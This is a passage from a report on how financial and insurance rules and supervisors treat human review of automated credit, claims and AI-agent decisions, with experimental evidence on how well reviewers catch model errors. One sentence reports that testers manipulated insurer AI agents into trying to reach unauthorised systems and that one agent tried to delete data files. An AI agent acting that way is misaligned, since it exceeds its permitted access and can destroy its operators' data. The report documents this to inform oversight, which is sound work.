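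An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. That wording could have included a score that a well-trained officer consults and usually follows. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed the definition to focus on higher-risk uses and simplify compliance. The final test is easier on lenders than the reasoning in SCHUFA, because a decision with a competent reviewer falls outside the rules, however closely it follows the score.

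Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. For significant decisions, which include granting or refusing a loan, they must assess the risks beforehand, notify consumers, explain the logic on request and offer an opt-out. In some cases, a business can offer an appeal to a human instead of the opt-out.

The rules cover less of finance than this suggests. The agency removed "insurance" from the list of significant decisions, and the privacy statute doesn't cover personal information that falls under California's Insurance Code anyway. The statute also exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including much of what banks hold about consumer borrowers.

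### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Unlike the data protection rules, the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act covers some financial models even when a person makes the final decision. Annex III lists AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not list car and home insurance or loans to companies. A listed system can be exempt from this category if it only does minor preparatory work, but not if it profiles people, so a bank cannot exempt a consumer credit score by adding a human reviewer.

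Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

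Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a bank does not have to have someone review each loan. It may be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to stop it. The bank could therefore satisfy Article 14 while all its loan decisions still counted as solely automated under the GDPR, and it would need to comply with both.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For systems listed in Annex III, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarifies an existing grace period for older systems. In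 general, a system already on the market by the application date is covered only once its design changes significantly.

### Clinicians and health insurance denials

Several US states reserve an insurer's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary for a qualified person. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to deny, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which applies from July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial on those grounds individually and to use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. A 2025 Texas law forbids the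 firms and insurers conducting these reviews from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part.

These laws do not let a health insurer automate a denial and offer an appeal instead, whereas the British and Californian data protection rules let a firm leave out the reviewer if it provides the safeguards. Health insurers can generally automate approvals, so the laws do little about claims that software pays by mistake. State insurance law also generally does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

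### What each test asks of a reviewer

| Rule | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Evidence beyond the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Competence, under regulators' guidance | To go against the recommendation | No minimum | All relevant data, under regulators' guidance |
| UK Act and draft guidance | Logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Discretion to alter the decision | Before it takes effect; no minimum | Data and factors behind the decision |
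| California's automated decision rules | How to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | No minimum | Any other relevant information |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Capacities, limits and automation bias | To disregard, reverse or stop | No minimum | No general duty to consult it |
| State clinician laws | A clinical licence | To decide the denial | No minimum | Clinical history in California |

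The rules are most alike on authority, which is also the easiest of the four for a bank to show on paper. A bank can write in a job description that loan officers may overrule the score. An officer's behaviour may depend more on whether she has to justify doing so in writing and explain it to a manager, which is harder to see from outside.

An officer who reads Dana's score and recorded income has considered data behind the decision, and might argue that this satisfies the British draft. But the officer would still miss the double counting, which only her bank statements reveal. California's requirement to analyse any other relevant information more clearly covers those statements.

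None of the rules sets a minimum time for human review. An officer with 240 applications in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is hardly enough to open six months of statements, let alone recognise transfers between a customer's own accounts. Lack of time can still count against a firm indirectly. The ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. Using licensed clinicians as reviewers does not solve this problem either, and health insurers have been sued over denials that doctors allegedly signed within seconds.

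### Losses that no customer contests

These laws mainly protect the individual. They let someone whom a bank has refused find out about the decision, contest it and have a person review it. This helps with wrongful refusals but does much less about wrongful approvals, which customers seldom contest. At a loss of £5,000 each, the 1,040 bad loans in the earlier example would cost the lender £5.2 million, and possibly none of the customers would have used these rights.

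Some of the duties reduce errors in general. The CJEU reads the GDPR as requiring sound statistical methods and measures to minimise errors where national law authorises automated decisions, and a more accurate credit score will usually lose the bank less money too. But the GDPR does not require a bank to add up its losses across all borrowers or hold enough capital to absorb them. It also covers only personal data, so it largely does not apply to an automated decision on a loan to a limited company.

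Passing a legal test also does not show that the reviews reduce errors. No rule in the table specifies what share of errors a reviewer must catch. Officers with the training, authority and documents could still correct only 30% of the model's errors while changing 1% of its correct outputs to wrong ones. At a model error rate of 2%, the bank would then make more wrong decisions than it would without review. For a supervisor concerned with the bank's losses, the legal label "human involvement" is therefore weak evidence that anyone is catching the model's mistakes.

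## How supervisors treat AI agents

Bank and insurance supervisors wrote most of their model risk rules for systems such as credit scoring models, which an institution can test before use and then monitor. AI agents do not fit these rules well. Supervisors differ on whether to apply the rules to agents anyway, and on whether a person should still approve an agent's actions.

### Where agents strain the rules

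Validation works best on a model with one well-defined task. The developers of a credit score can list its inputs, and validators know which later events to compare with its output. A claims agent, by contrast, may choose to search a policy database, email a garage or look up the weather on the day of an accident. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that testers at a large life insurer could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files. Validators who tested only the agents' intended tasks would probably have missed this behaviour.

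Validators also approve a particular version of an agent. Suppose a bank validates a lending agent in March and its supplier updates the underlying language model in June. The agent may now treat overtime pay differently, even though the bank has changed nothing. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, warns in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that version changes can worsen performance and that it may be impossible to return to the old version.

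A bank can also change an agent without changing the language model, by editing the agent's instructions or the documents it reads. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), experts from finance, technology and academia discussed how the British model risk principles apply to prompts and to retrieval layers, the software that fetches documents for a model. A bank would not have time to revalidate its lending agent after every edit to its lending policy, but if it never did, the agent in use would gradually become different from the one it approved.

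A conventional scorecard always gives the same applicant the same score, but a language model may answer the same request differently from one run to the next, and small changes in wording can change its answer considerably. Suppose an insurer's agent wrongly rejects a particular storm damage claim in one run out of ten. Validators who run the claim once have a 90% chance of missing the error. They would need to run that one claim 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

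When a bank uses a credit score, an officer or a separate rule can stop a mistake before the bank acts on it. An agent that reads an invoice and pays it leaves no opportunity for that check, so the bank may not discover a misread figure until after the payment. The FSB suggests that banks can restore the check by denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the transaction. The problem predates agents, since trading algorithms and card fraud systems have long acted on their own output.

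The rules also assume that somebody owns the model. Cognitive World's *Agentic AI Fails in the Layer SR 26-2 Left to You* describes an agent that moves money between accounts within a bank. The treasury department counts funds as available once nobody else has a claim on them, the risk department applies a daily limit, the ledger's definition is based on settlement times, and the reporting team has its own test. The agent merges these four definitions of available funds into one and makes the transfer. If the transfer is wrong, each department can show that its own definition was correct. An opinion article in American Banker asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for every agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first".

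Older models also fit some of these assumptions poorly. Banks recalibrate credit scores, and several departments may use the same score. But a recalibrated model still produces a score from a known list of inputs, whereas an agent can fit all five assumptions poorly while processing one loan application.

### American, British and Canadian rules

The US guidance of April 2026 (Federal Reserve SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13) excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, such as machine-learning credit scores.

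Banks still have to govern their agents despite the exclusion. According to a footnote to the guidance, quoted by the software vendor Cutover, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls on anything the guidance does not cover. A bank therefore has to work out for itself how to test an agent.

Even for models in scope, the guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In April the agencies announced that they plan to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

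The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles (SS1/23, amended in April 2026) cover AI models. Under them, a bank should make a senior manager responsible for all of its model risk management. OSFI's Guideline E-23 covers AI models at banks and insurers in Canada, but it takes effect only in May 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will work for agents.

The best argument for the American approach is that existing validation methods may not work on agents. At three roundtables that the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants said that traditional validation would be unsustainable as generative and agentic systems spread (Bank of England, 2026). Validators usually try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, and participants did not think this was feasible for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and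 limits on outcomes. If they are right, applying traditional validation to agents would produce long reports with little useful information. Rules written for today's agents might also be out of date within a year or two.

However, the exclusion leaves each bank to devise its own tests, so two banks could buy the same agent and test it quite differently. The boundary is also awkward when one decision uses both kinds of model. In Dana's application, a language model might extract her income from the bank statements and a conventional scorecard might then rate her. Only the scorecard would be in scope, even though the mistake is in the income that the language model extracted.

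Under a broad definition like Canada's, a bank can enter both parts in one inventory and record that the first feeds the second. It can tell which rules apply without first deciding whether a system is "agentic". Participants at the British roundtables supported the framework, and several called SS1/23 pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Their praise is somewhat weaker evidence because they were talking to their own supervisor, though they also criticised validation in the same meetings.

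Including AI agents in model risk rules has drawbacks. Participants reported that the risk staff who check the business units' work were cautious about AI, which could delay its use. A shortage of AI skills and the wish to be able to prove compliance may partly explain this caution. A bank that operates in all three countries also has to satisfy different rules for the same agent, and participants said such differences raised costs and kept firms from using AI across borders.

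Neither approach gives supervisors a tested method for validating an agent. The main practical advantage of the British and Canadian rules is that a supervisor can expect to find the agent in the model inventory, with a risk rating and an owner. The Bank of England told Parliament that its Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the whole financial system, had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

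### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the American gap with a framework for its bank examiners. Following an executive order, the framework calls AI "Super Intelligence". The term covers everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, which can include a simple agent that follows fixed rules, although researchers normally use it for a system far more capable than people.

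The framework is intended mainly for generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers other systems. Its sixteen components range from permitted use to internal audit. It is not binding, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework does not even set supervisory expectations. Most of its advice describes what a bank "may" do. It is useful to a bank because it indicates what an examiner is likely to ask.

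Before using an agent, a bank may set out what it is allowed to do by recording its purpose, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. This record partly replaces the limits that a credit-scoring model has because its task is narrow. It helps only if software enforces the limits, since an agent that can reach the payments system may use it even if the record prohibits this.

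The OCC distinguishes human control in the loop from human control on the loop, which requires both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An analyst who watches 600 settlements an hour and has to phone another department to stop them has the authority but little practical ability. How involved a human should be depends on factors such as the possible consequences, the agent's autonomy, whether its actions are reversible and how many it takes.

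The OCC's criteria for rating risk (consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight) can conflict. An agent that refunds disputed card payments of up to $50 can do little harm with any one refund, but it acts without human approval. An agent that prepares mortgage approvals handles far larger sums, but an officer has to sign each approval. The bank has to decide which agent needs stronger controls, and that may depend on how many refunds the first agent makes in a night and how carefully the officer reads the mortgage files.

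A bank that lowers the mortgage agent's risk rating because an officer signs each approval may also test the agent less often. If the officer signs without reading, the agent in effect decides alone, and with less testing the bank is less likely to find out. The bank could avoid this by rating the agent as if nobody reviewed its work, and lowering the rating only once it has evidence that the reviews catch errors.

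OCC examiners are not supposed to treat Super Intelligence as a separate category of risk. A bad loan made by an agent still counts as credit risk, and a mistaken payment as operational risk. This keeps responsibility with the people who already manage those risks, but a bank may have no single total showing how much it depends on agents, and the OCC does not require one.

### The FSB's twelve practices

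The FSB consulted on twelve sound practices in June 2026 and published the final version on 15 October. The practices are voluntary. Four concern the whole organisation: direction from the board, clear responsibilities, a risk framework with proper records, and the ability to adapt as the technology changes. The other eight apply to individual uses of AI: assessing how material and risky each use is, choosing suitable technology, looking after the data, understanding how the system produces its results, testing and monitoring it, providing human oversight, protecting it against cyberattacks, and managing its suppliers.

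The consultation report lists six forms of human oversight, which differ in whether they can stop a particular mistake. The table applies them to an agent about to pay out a loan it should have refused.

| Form of oversight | What people do | Can it stop this loan? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Yes, if the reviewer spots the error |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from a monitoring system | Only if an alert holds up the payment |
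| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary | Only if someone notices in time |
| Human-in-command | Set the agent's autonomy and limits | Only if the loan exceeds a limit |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | Usually not, but it stops later ones |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against decisions | No |

The FSB intends human-in-command oversight for highly autonomous systems such as agents. It also suggests that people approve an agent's high-risk actions, and that transactions above a certain value need one or even two human approvals. The Asian Banker leaves out these approvals. It takes human-in-command to mean high-level oversight instead of approval of individual decisions, because reviewing each decision does not scale. The FSB also suggests that institutions give each agent its own identifier, limit the systems it can reach, record its intermediate steps,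 and investigate reviewers who always approve what an agent recommends.

One of the FSB's case studies shows how a bank can combine these forms. A large international bank uses an agent to look for new patterns of fraud and propose rules to detect them. Analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in a year. The analysts are in the loop for the rules but not for the millions of payments the bank processes each day. A bad rule that they approve could block many legitimate payments before anyone reviews one.

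The industry's response was mostly supportive. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists the American Bankers Association and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association among those who commented. GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms in Europe, Asia and North America, welcomed the practices but asked the FSB to make clear that its examples were optional and not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. It argued that for low-risk and internal uses, automated controls and alerts may work as well as manual review and be easier to sustain.

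GFMA argued that approval before use is not enough for systems whose capabilities can change later. It called for continuous monitoring and for records that let auditors trace every step an agent takes. It also pointed out that the few companies that supply most large language models do not give banks access to their training data or testing methods. A bank can therefore validate how such a model behaves in the bank's own processes, but not how the supplier built it.

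The FSB had suggested treating AI agents as "synthetic employees" and adapting personnel controls to them, but GFMA preferred to concentrate on accountability and traceability. The comparison with employees is somewhat useful, since banks already know how to limit what a new clerk can approve. But an agent can't be disciplined, so the bank still has to name a person who answers for what the agent does.

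According to DIGIT, the final report covers agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers in more detail than the consultation did. GFMA had raised all four subjects, though on documentation it had asked for more flexibility, not more detail.

### Guidance for insurers

Insurers outside Canada have less guidance on model risk than banks do, but supervisors have published guidance on AI in general. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion on AI governance and risk management in August 2025. It covers AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, such as those used to price car insurance and handle claims. In it, EIOPA explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI, without adding new obligations. EIOPA expects insurers to assess the impact of each system and choose measures proportionate to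 that impact, including human oversight.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) took a similar approach in its July 2025 application paper on the supervision of AI. The paper explains how the IAIS's existing principles for insurance supervision apply to AI and sets no new standards. Under those principles, an insurer's board and senior management remain responsible for its use of AI. The paper also covers fairness and customer redress, which model risk rules for banks largely leave to other laws.

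In the United States, where the states regulate insurance, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. State insurance departments can issue it to the companies they regulate, and about half have done so. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for the AI systems it uses in decisions that affect consumers. The strength of its controls should depend on the nature of the decision, the possible harm to consumers, how much people are involved in the final decision, whether the insurer can explain the outcome, and how much it relies on outside suppliers.

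The NAIC and the OCC both consider consequences and human involvement, but their criteria differ in whose loss counts. Under the NAIC's bulletin, a wrongly refused claim of $800 matters because it harms the policyholder, even if the insurer saves money. Like the OCC, the NAIC lets human involvement affect the controls, so its approach has the same weakness if the reviewer approves everything.

None of these three documents sets separate rules for agents. An insurer that lets an agent settle claims has to infer from general principles how often to retest it, who should own it, and which payments a person must approve.

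### The dispute over human review

Some lawmakers and officials want a person to make or approve each material decision. In insurance, some state laws allow only clinicians to issue medical denials, and the FSB cites approving a health insurance claim as a case where a human in the loop might be appropriate. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* quotes a description of the Bank of England's approach as "a copilot, not an autopilot", with a human somewhere in the loop, which leaves open where in the process that person would act.

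Other officials put more weight on accountability and limits to what the system can do. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, told central bankers at Sintra that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She suggested that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks" may be necessary, and raised the possibility of kill switches that could stop trading across a whole market. A month earlier, Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered overall accountability more important. The FCA's chief executive was closer to the middle, saying in a speech quoted by Burges Salmon (2026) that accountability "must remain clear" and also calling for "the right human oversight".

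The argument for individual review is that a reviewer can stop a wrong payment before the money leaves. Holding a senior manager accountable gives that manager a reason to install good controls, but it does not itself detect a bad loan or recover the money. If an insurer wrongly refuses to cover an operation, identifying the responsible executive does little to help the policyholder.

Those who favour limits and monitoring reply that human review may be only a formality. The FSB says that misconceptions weaken oversight, including the belief that human involvement ensures it is effective. It says reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The legal tests for human involvement cover ability and authority but barely cover incentives, and reviewers have a reason to approve quickly if their employer judges them by how many files they complete.

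Volume adds to the problem. One insurer in the FSB's case studies receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary underwriting assessments. AI now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, or about 50 hours a month in total, and an underwriter reviews the draft. If each review took five minutes, the reviews would take about 333 hours a month. Human review would then be the slowest part of the process, and managers who want faster quotes would be tempted to shorten it.

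Supporters of human review can answer that this is a reason to hire enough reviewers or use fewer agents, not to remove the person. The FSB expects institutions to use more AI to monitor other AI as their systems multiply. Supporters of review can object that models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes, so the monitor may miss what the agent missed. Limits on agents have a similar weakness, because they stop only what somebody anticipated.

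The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Breeden doubted that a human could be in the loop for every agent action, which is compatible with requiring one for large loans. GFMA objected to compulsory manual review mainly for low-risk and internal uses. It also wrote that oversight should be judged by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step exists, which a supporter of individual review could accept. Experiments can measure how many errors reviewers catch, and a supervisor can ask a bank for the same evidence about its own staff.

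There is still no agreement on which decisions are material or who decides this. Bowman (2026), who chairs the committee that commissioned the practices, told the FSB's consultation event in *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* that materiality should shape the controls and that lower-risk uses should face lighter ones. GFMA noted that the consultation report relied on materiality throughout without defining it, and argued that firms are best placed to assess it. If supervisors accept this, a bank that finds human review expensive can do less of it by raising the threshold for what counts as material.

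An approval threshold for single decisions can also fail to prevent a large total loss. Suppose a fault makes an agent issue 2,000 wrong refunds of £45 in one night. The bank loses £90,000, but each refund is far too small to need a person's approval. A cap of £5,000 a night on total refunds would stop the agent after 111 of them, without a reviewer. The cap would not help an applicant whom the agent wrongly refuses a mortgage, because a refusal pays out nothing and triggers no alert. Her best chance of a correction before the decision takes effect is for an officer to review the file.

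## Experiments on people who review AI decisions

A loan officer who reviews a file can correct the model only if she notices that it is wrong. Experiments can measure how often reviewers notice the model's errors and how often they overturn correct recommendations, because the researchers know the right answer in each case.

Automation bias lowers d, the share of the model's errors that reviewers correct. Reviewers may also distrust correct output because it comes from a machine. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and it raises f, the share of correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions only automation bias, but algorithm aversion was the more obvious problem in the European Commission's experiment.

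### The Joint Research Centre's study

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct an AI system that discriminates. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first lent 528 members of the public 100 units each, worth €4.30, to get borrowers whose behaviour they knew. The loan grew to 300 units, and each borrower could repay any amount; the average was 108 units. The bankers later saw 12 pairs of these borrowers, with their gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and chose one of each pair to lend to. Each banker's pay depended on what one of the chosen borrowers had repaid. The human resources staff made similar choices about whom to hire for an arithmetic task.

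About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the lending models were 92% accurate for the generic AI and 85% for the fair one. Both figures may be too high because the team did not test the models on a separate set of people.

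Bankers made little use of the AI's grades. Even when the AI rated one applicant two steps above the other, the widest gap in the experiment, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Bankers with the generic AI chose borrowers who repaid 109.8 units on average, compared with 109.1 for bankers without AI. If they had always followed the AI, the average would have been 119.8. For bankers with the fair AI, the average was 107.2 and would have been 114.9 if they had always followed it.

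A follow rate this low would cause many wrong decisions in ordinary loan approvals. Suppose reviewers follow 55% of a model's yes-or-no recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. They would correct 45% of the model's errors but also overturn 45% of its right answers. If the model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, 46 of the final decisions would be wrong.

The grades did affect who was successful. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and reversed with the generic AI. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove German participants' existing bias against Italian applicants. Reviewers therefore adopted some of the generic AI's discrimination without gaining its accuracy.

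Participants also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they hadn't, and participants rated the two systems as equally fair even though the researchers had explained the difference between them. In interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they put their employer's interests first and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

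Some of the distrust may have been sensible, since the task was unfamiliar and several professionals doubted that software could rate an interview. The results are good evidence that a human reviewer does not automatically remove discrimination. However, a banker who has used the same credit score for ten years may follow it far more often than these professionals followed the software.

### Loan specialists with a credit score

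In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) used a task much closer to ordinary underwriting. They recruited 149 loan specialists in the United States, with an average of 12 years' experience, and showed them simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit. The researchers knew which borrowers had repaid on time and had an AI model trained on data from about 300,000 applicants.

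After ten practice cases, each specialist made 50 decisions, ten under each of five conditions. Specialists received a flat fee plus 10 cents for each correct decision.

| What the specialist saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and the AI's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Application and whether that probability exceeded 30% | 69% |
| Application and whether it exceeded 50% | 74% |
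| Application and whether it exceeded 70% | 67% |
| No specialist: AI alone | 82% |

On their own, the specialists did little better than a lender that approved everyone, which would have been right 66% of the time. Seeing the AI's probability made no statistically significant difference. A simple yes or no on whether repayment was more likely than not helped most. This gave specialists less information than the probability, but they made better use of it and decided about three seconds faster.

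Even with the best display, the specialists made the AI's results worse. The AI alone would have made 18 wrong decisions per 100, and the specialists made 26. If they corrected half of the AI's 18 errors, they must also have overturned 17 of its 82 right answers, or 21%. To match the AI's error rate while correcting half its errors, they could have overturned only 11% of its right answers.

The main reason is that the specialists had no information the AI lacked. The AI had every detail on the application, and the specialists' own impressions did not improve on its prediction. An underwriter in a bank can phone an employer or read bank statements, which would have exposed the mistake in Dana's application. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against paying someone to review the same data again, but it provides much less evidence about reviewers who gather new information.

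### Experiments inside lenders and banks

Human review has looked better in experiments that used an institution's real cases. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu discusses *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment in which loan evaluators reviewed the recommendations of a highly accurate algorithm. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. The improvement came from a small number of cases in which evaluators noticed that the factors behind a recommendation contradicted each other. Evaluators made decisions worse when they disagreed with the algorithm too often.

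Evaluators who could see those factors did not disagree with the AI much more often than those who could not, but they were right more often when they did. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Two groups of reviewers can therefore have almost the same override rate while one catches many more errors.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, a study at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. Their decisions also showed less gender bias.

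*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found a more neutral result for investment advice. The study, conducted with a large European savings bank, compared pure AI advice with advice on which a human banker had the final say. The bankers did not lower the quality of the advice. Customers were more likely to follow it when a banker was involved, especially on riskier decisions, and this left them better off. The bankers helped mainly by persuading customers, rather than by catching errors.

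### Fraud and insurance claims

The experiments on fraud show why it matters which cases reach a reviewer. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), 167 security analysts each sort a queue of 25 emails. The AI agent finds 80% of the malicious emails, and 80% of the emails it flags are malicious. When it labels an email harmless, it is right 95% of the time.

These rates imply that about five emails in a queue of 25 are malicious. The agent flags four of them, misses one, and also flags one harmless email. In normal use, the product closes the emails it considers harmless, so analysts see only the five it flagged. A perfect analyst would correct the false alarm but never see the malicious email that the agent missed. In the experiment, one group sees the agent's verdicts and reasons but still checks all 25 emails. The researchers can compare this group with 52 analysts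 who work without AI. Similarly, if a bank's staff review only the payments that its fraud system has blocked, they don't see the fraud that the system missed.

For insurance, the closest evidence concerns photographs rather than AI recommendations. Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, reports that experienced professionals were no better than chance at spotting AI-altered photographs of car damage. If an insurer's software approves a claim based on such a photograph, a handler looking at the same photograph is unlikely to catch the fraud. The handler would need something else, such as a second photograph or a call to the garage.

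### Human-AI pairs against the better of the two

The best-known summary of older experiments is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. This meta-analysis pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

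In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, the yes-or-no signal raised the specialists' accuracy from 68% to 74%, but the AI alone reached 82%. The combination therefore failed the meta-analysis's demanding standard, which compares it with whichever is more accurate alone, the human or the AI. A bank that has to keep a human reviewer for legal reasons may care more about the improvement over the specialists alone, whereas one deciding whether to have a reviewer at all should look at the comparison with the AI alone.

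Results also vary widely around this average, depending on the task. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone and Almaatouq work, combining people and AI is most promising for tasks where people working alone outperform the AI, and for creating content. Approving a loan from a standard application is neither kind of task.

Later studies help to explain when combining people and AI improves decisions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 case descriptions. Groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone,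 because doctors and machines made different errors. In banks, by contrast, one officer typically sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision.

These results do not overturn the meta-analysis, but they make its average a poor guide to any particular bank.

### Explanations

An explanation helps only if the reviewer reads it and it contains a clue to the error. Lu's evaluators had such a clue when the algorithm's factors contradicted each other. An explanation of Dana's approval would probably list "high income" first, which fits an approval and gives no hint that the income itself is wrong.

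Other experiments found little or no benefit. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants with AI saw a grade for each characteristic but earned no more than those without it. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice.

Many people may barely look at explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared highlighted data, full text and bar charts with no explanation, among 283 participants. Participants spent anywhere from one second to several minutes considering the data and the AI's suggestion, and half of the final decisions took less than six seconds. A bank that adds a paragraph of reasons to each recommendation should check how long its officers keep the page open.

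### Effort and time

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to fix a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Many approval systems also make correction harder, because an officer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a justification to reject it.

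The effect of deadlines is less clear. Dreyfuss and Hoong let specialists take as long as they wanted, and specialists with the best display spent about 43 seconds on each application. An officer with two minutes per file would have more time, but a real file is much longer than the experiment's short form. The specialists were not good reviewers even without time pressure, and a tight deadline could make them worse.

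### Rare errors

Most experiments use AI that is wrong often enough for researchers to observe how reviewers handle its errors. Dreyfuss and Hoong's AI was wrong in 18% of cases. If its error rate had been 0.5%, the experiment's 7,450 decisions would have contained only about 37 errors, or one for every four specialists, which is too few to estimate an individual reviewer's d.

In theory, reviewers pay less attention as errors become rarer. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua used a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters to test a related prediction, that people reviewing a strong algorithm can make worse decisions than people reviewing a weaker one. In the Joint Research Centre's data, however, participants followed the more accurate generic AI no more often than the fair one, perhaps because they distrusted both. Attention can decline only once the reviewer trusts the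 model, which takes longer than 12 decisions.

If detection does fall in this way, the correction rates from experiments are too optimistic for a bank with a good model.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some designers of review systems want the officer to form a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that it cannot sway her. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this by randomly showing specialists the application first in nine cases out of ten and the AI's signal first in the rest. They also varied whether specialists had to estimate the chance of repayment before seeing the second piece of information. Neither change systematically affected the decisions.

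Only a tenth of the cases showed the AI's signal first, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of doing so. Specialists usually formed an opinion before seeing the signal, which is supposed to be safer, but they still did worse than the AI. A first opinion based on the same application gives the reviewer little new information for correcting the AI, and it may make her too attached to her own wrong answer.

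### Incentives

Paying reviewers for good results can have side effects. For *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) recruited participants online (2,512, according to Recruiting News Network) to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. When an explanation revealed that the AI had marked down borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable.

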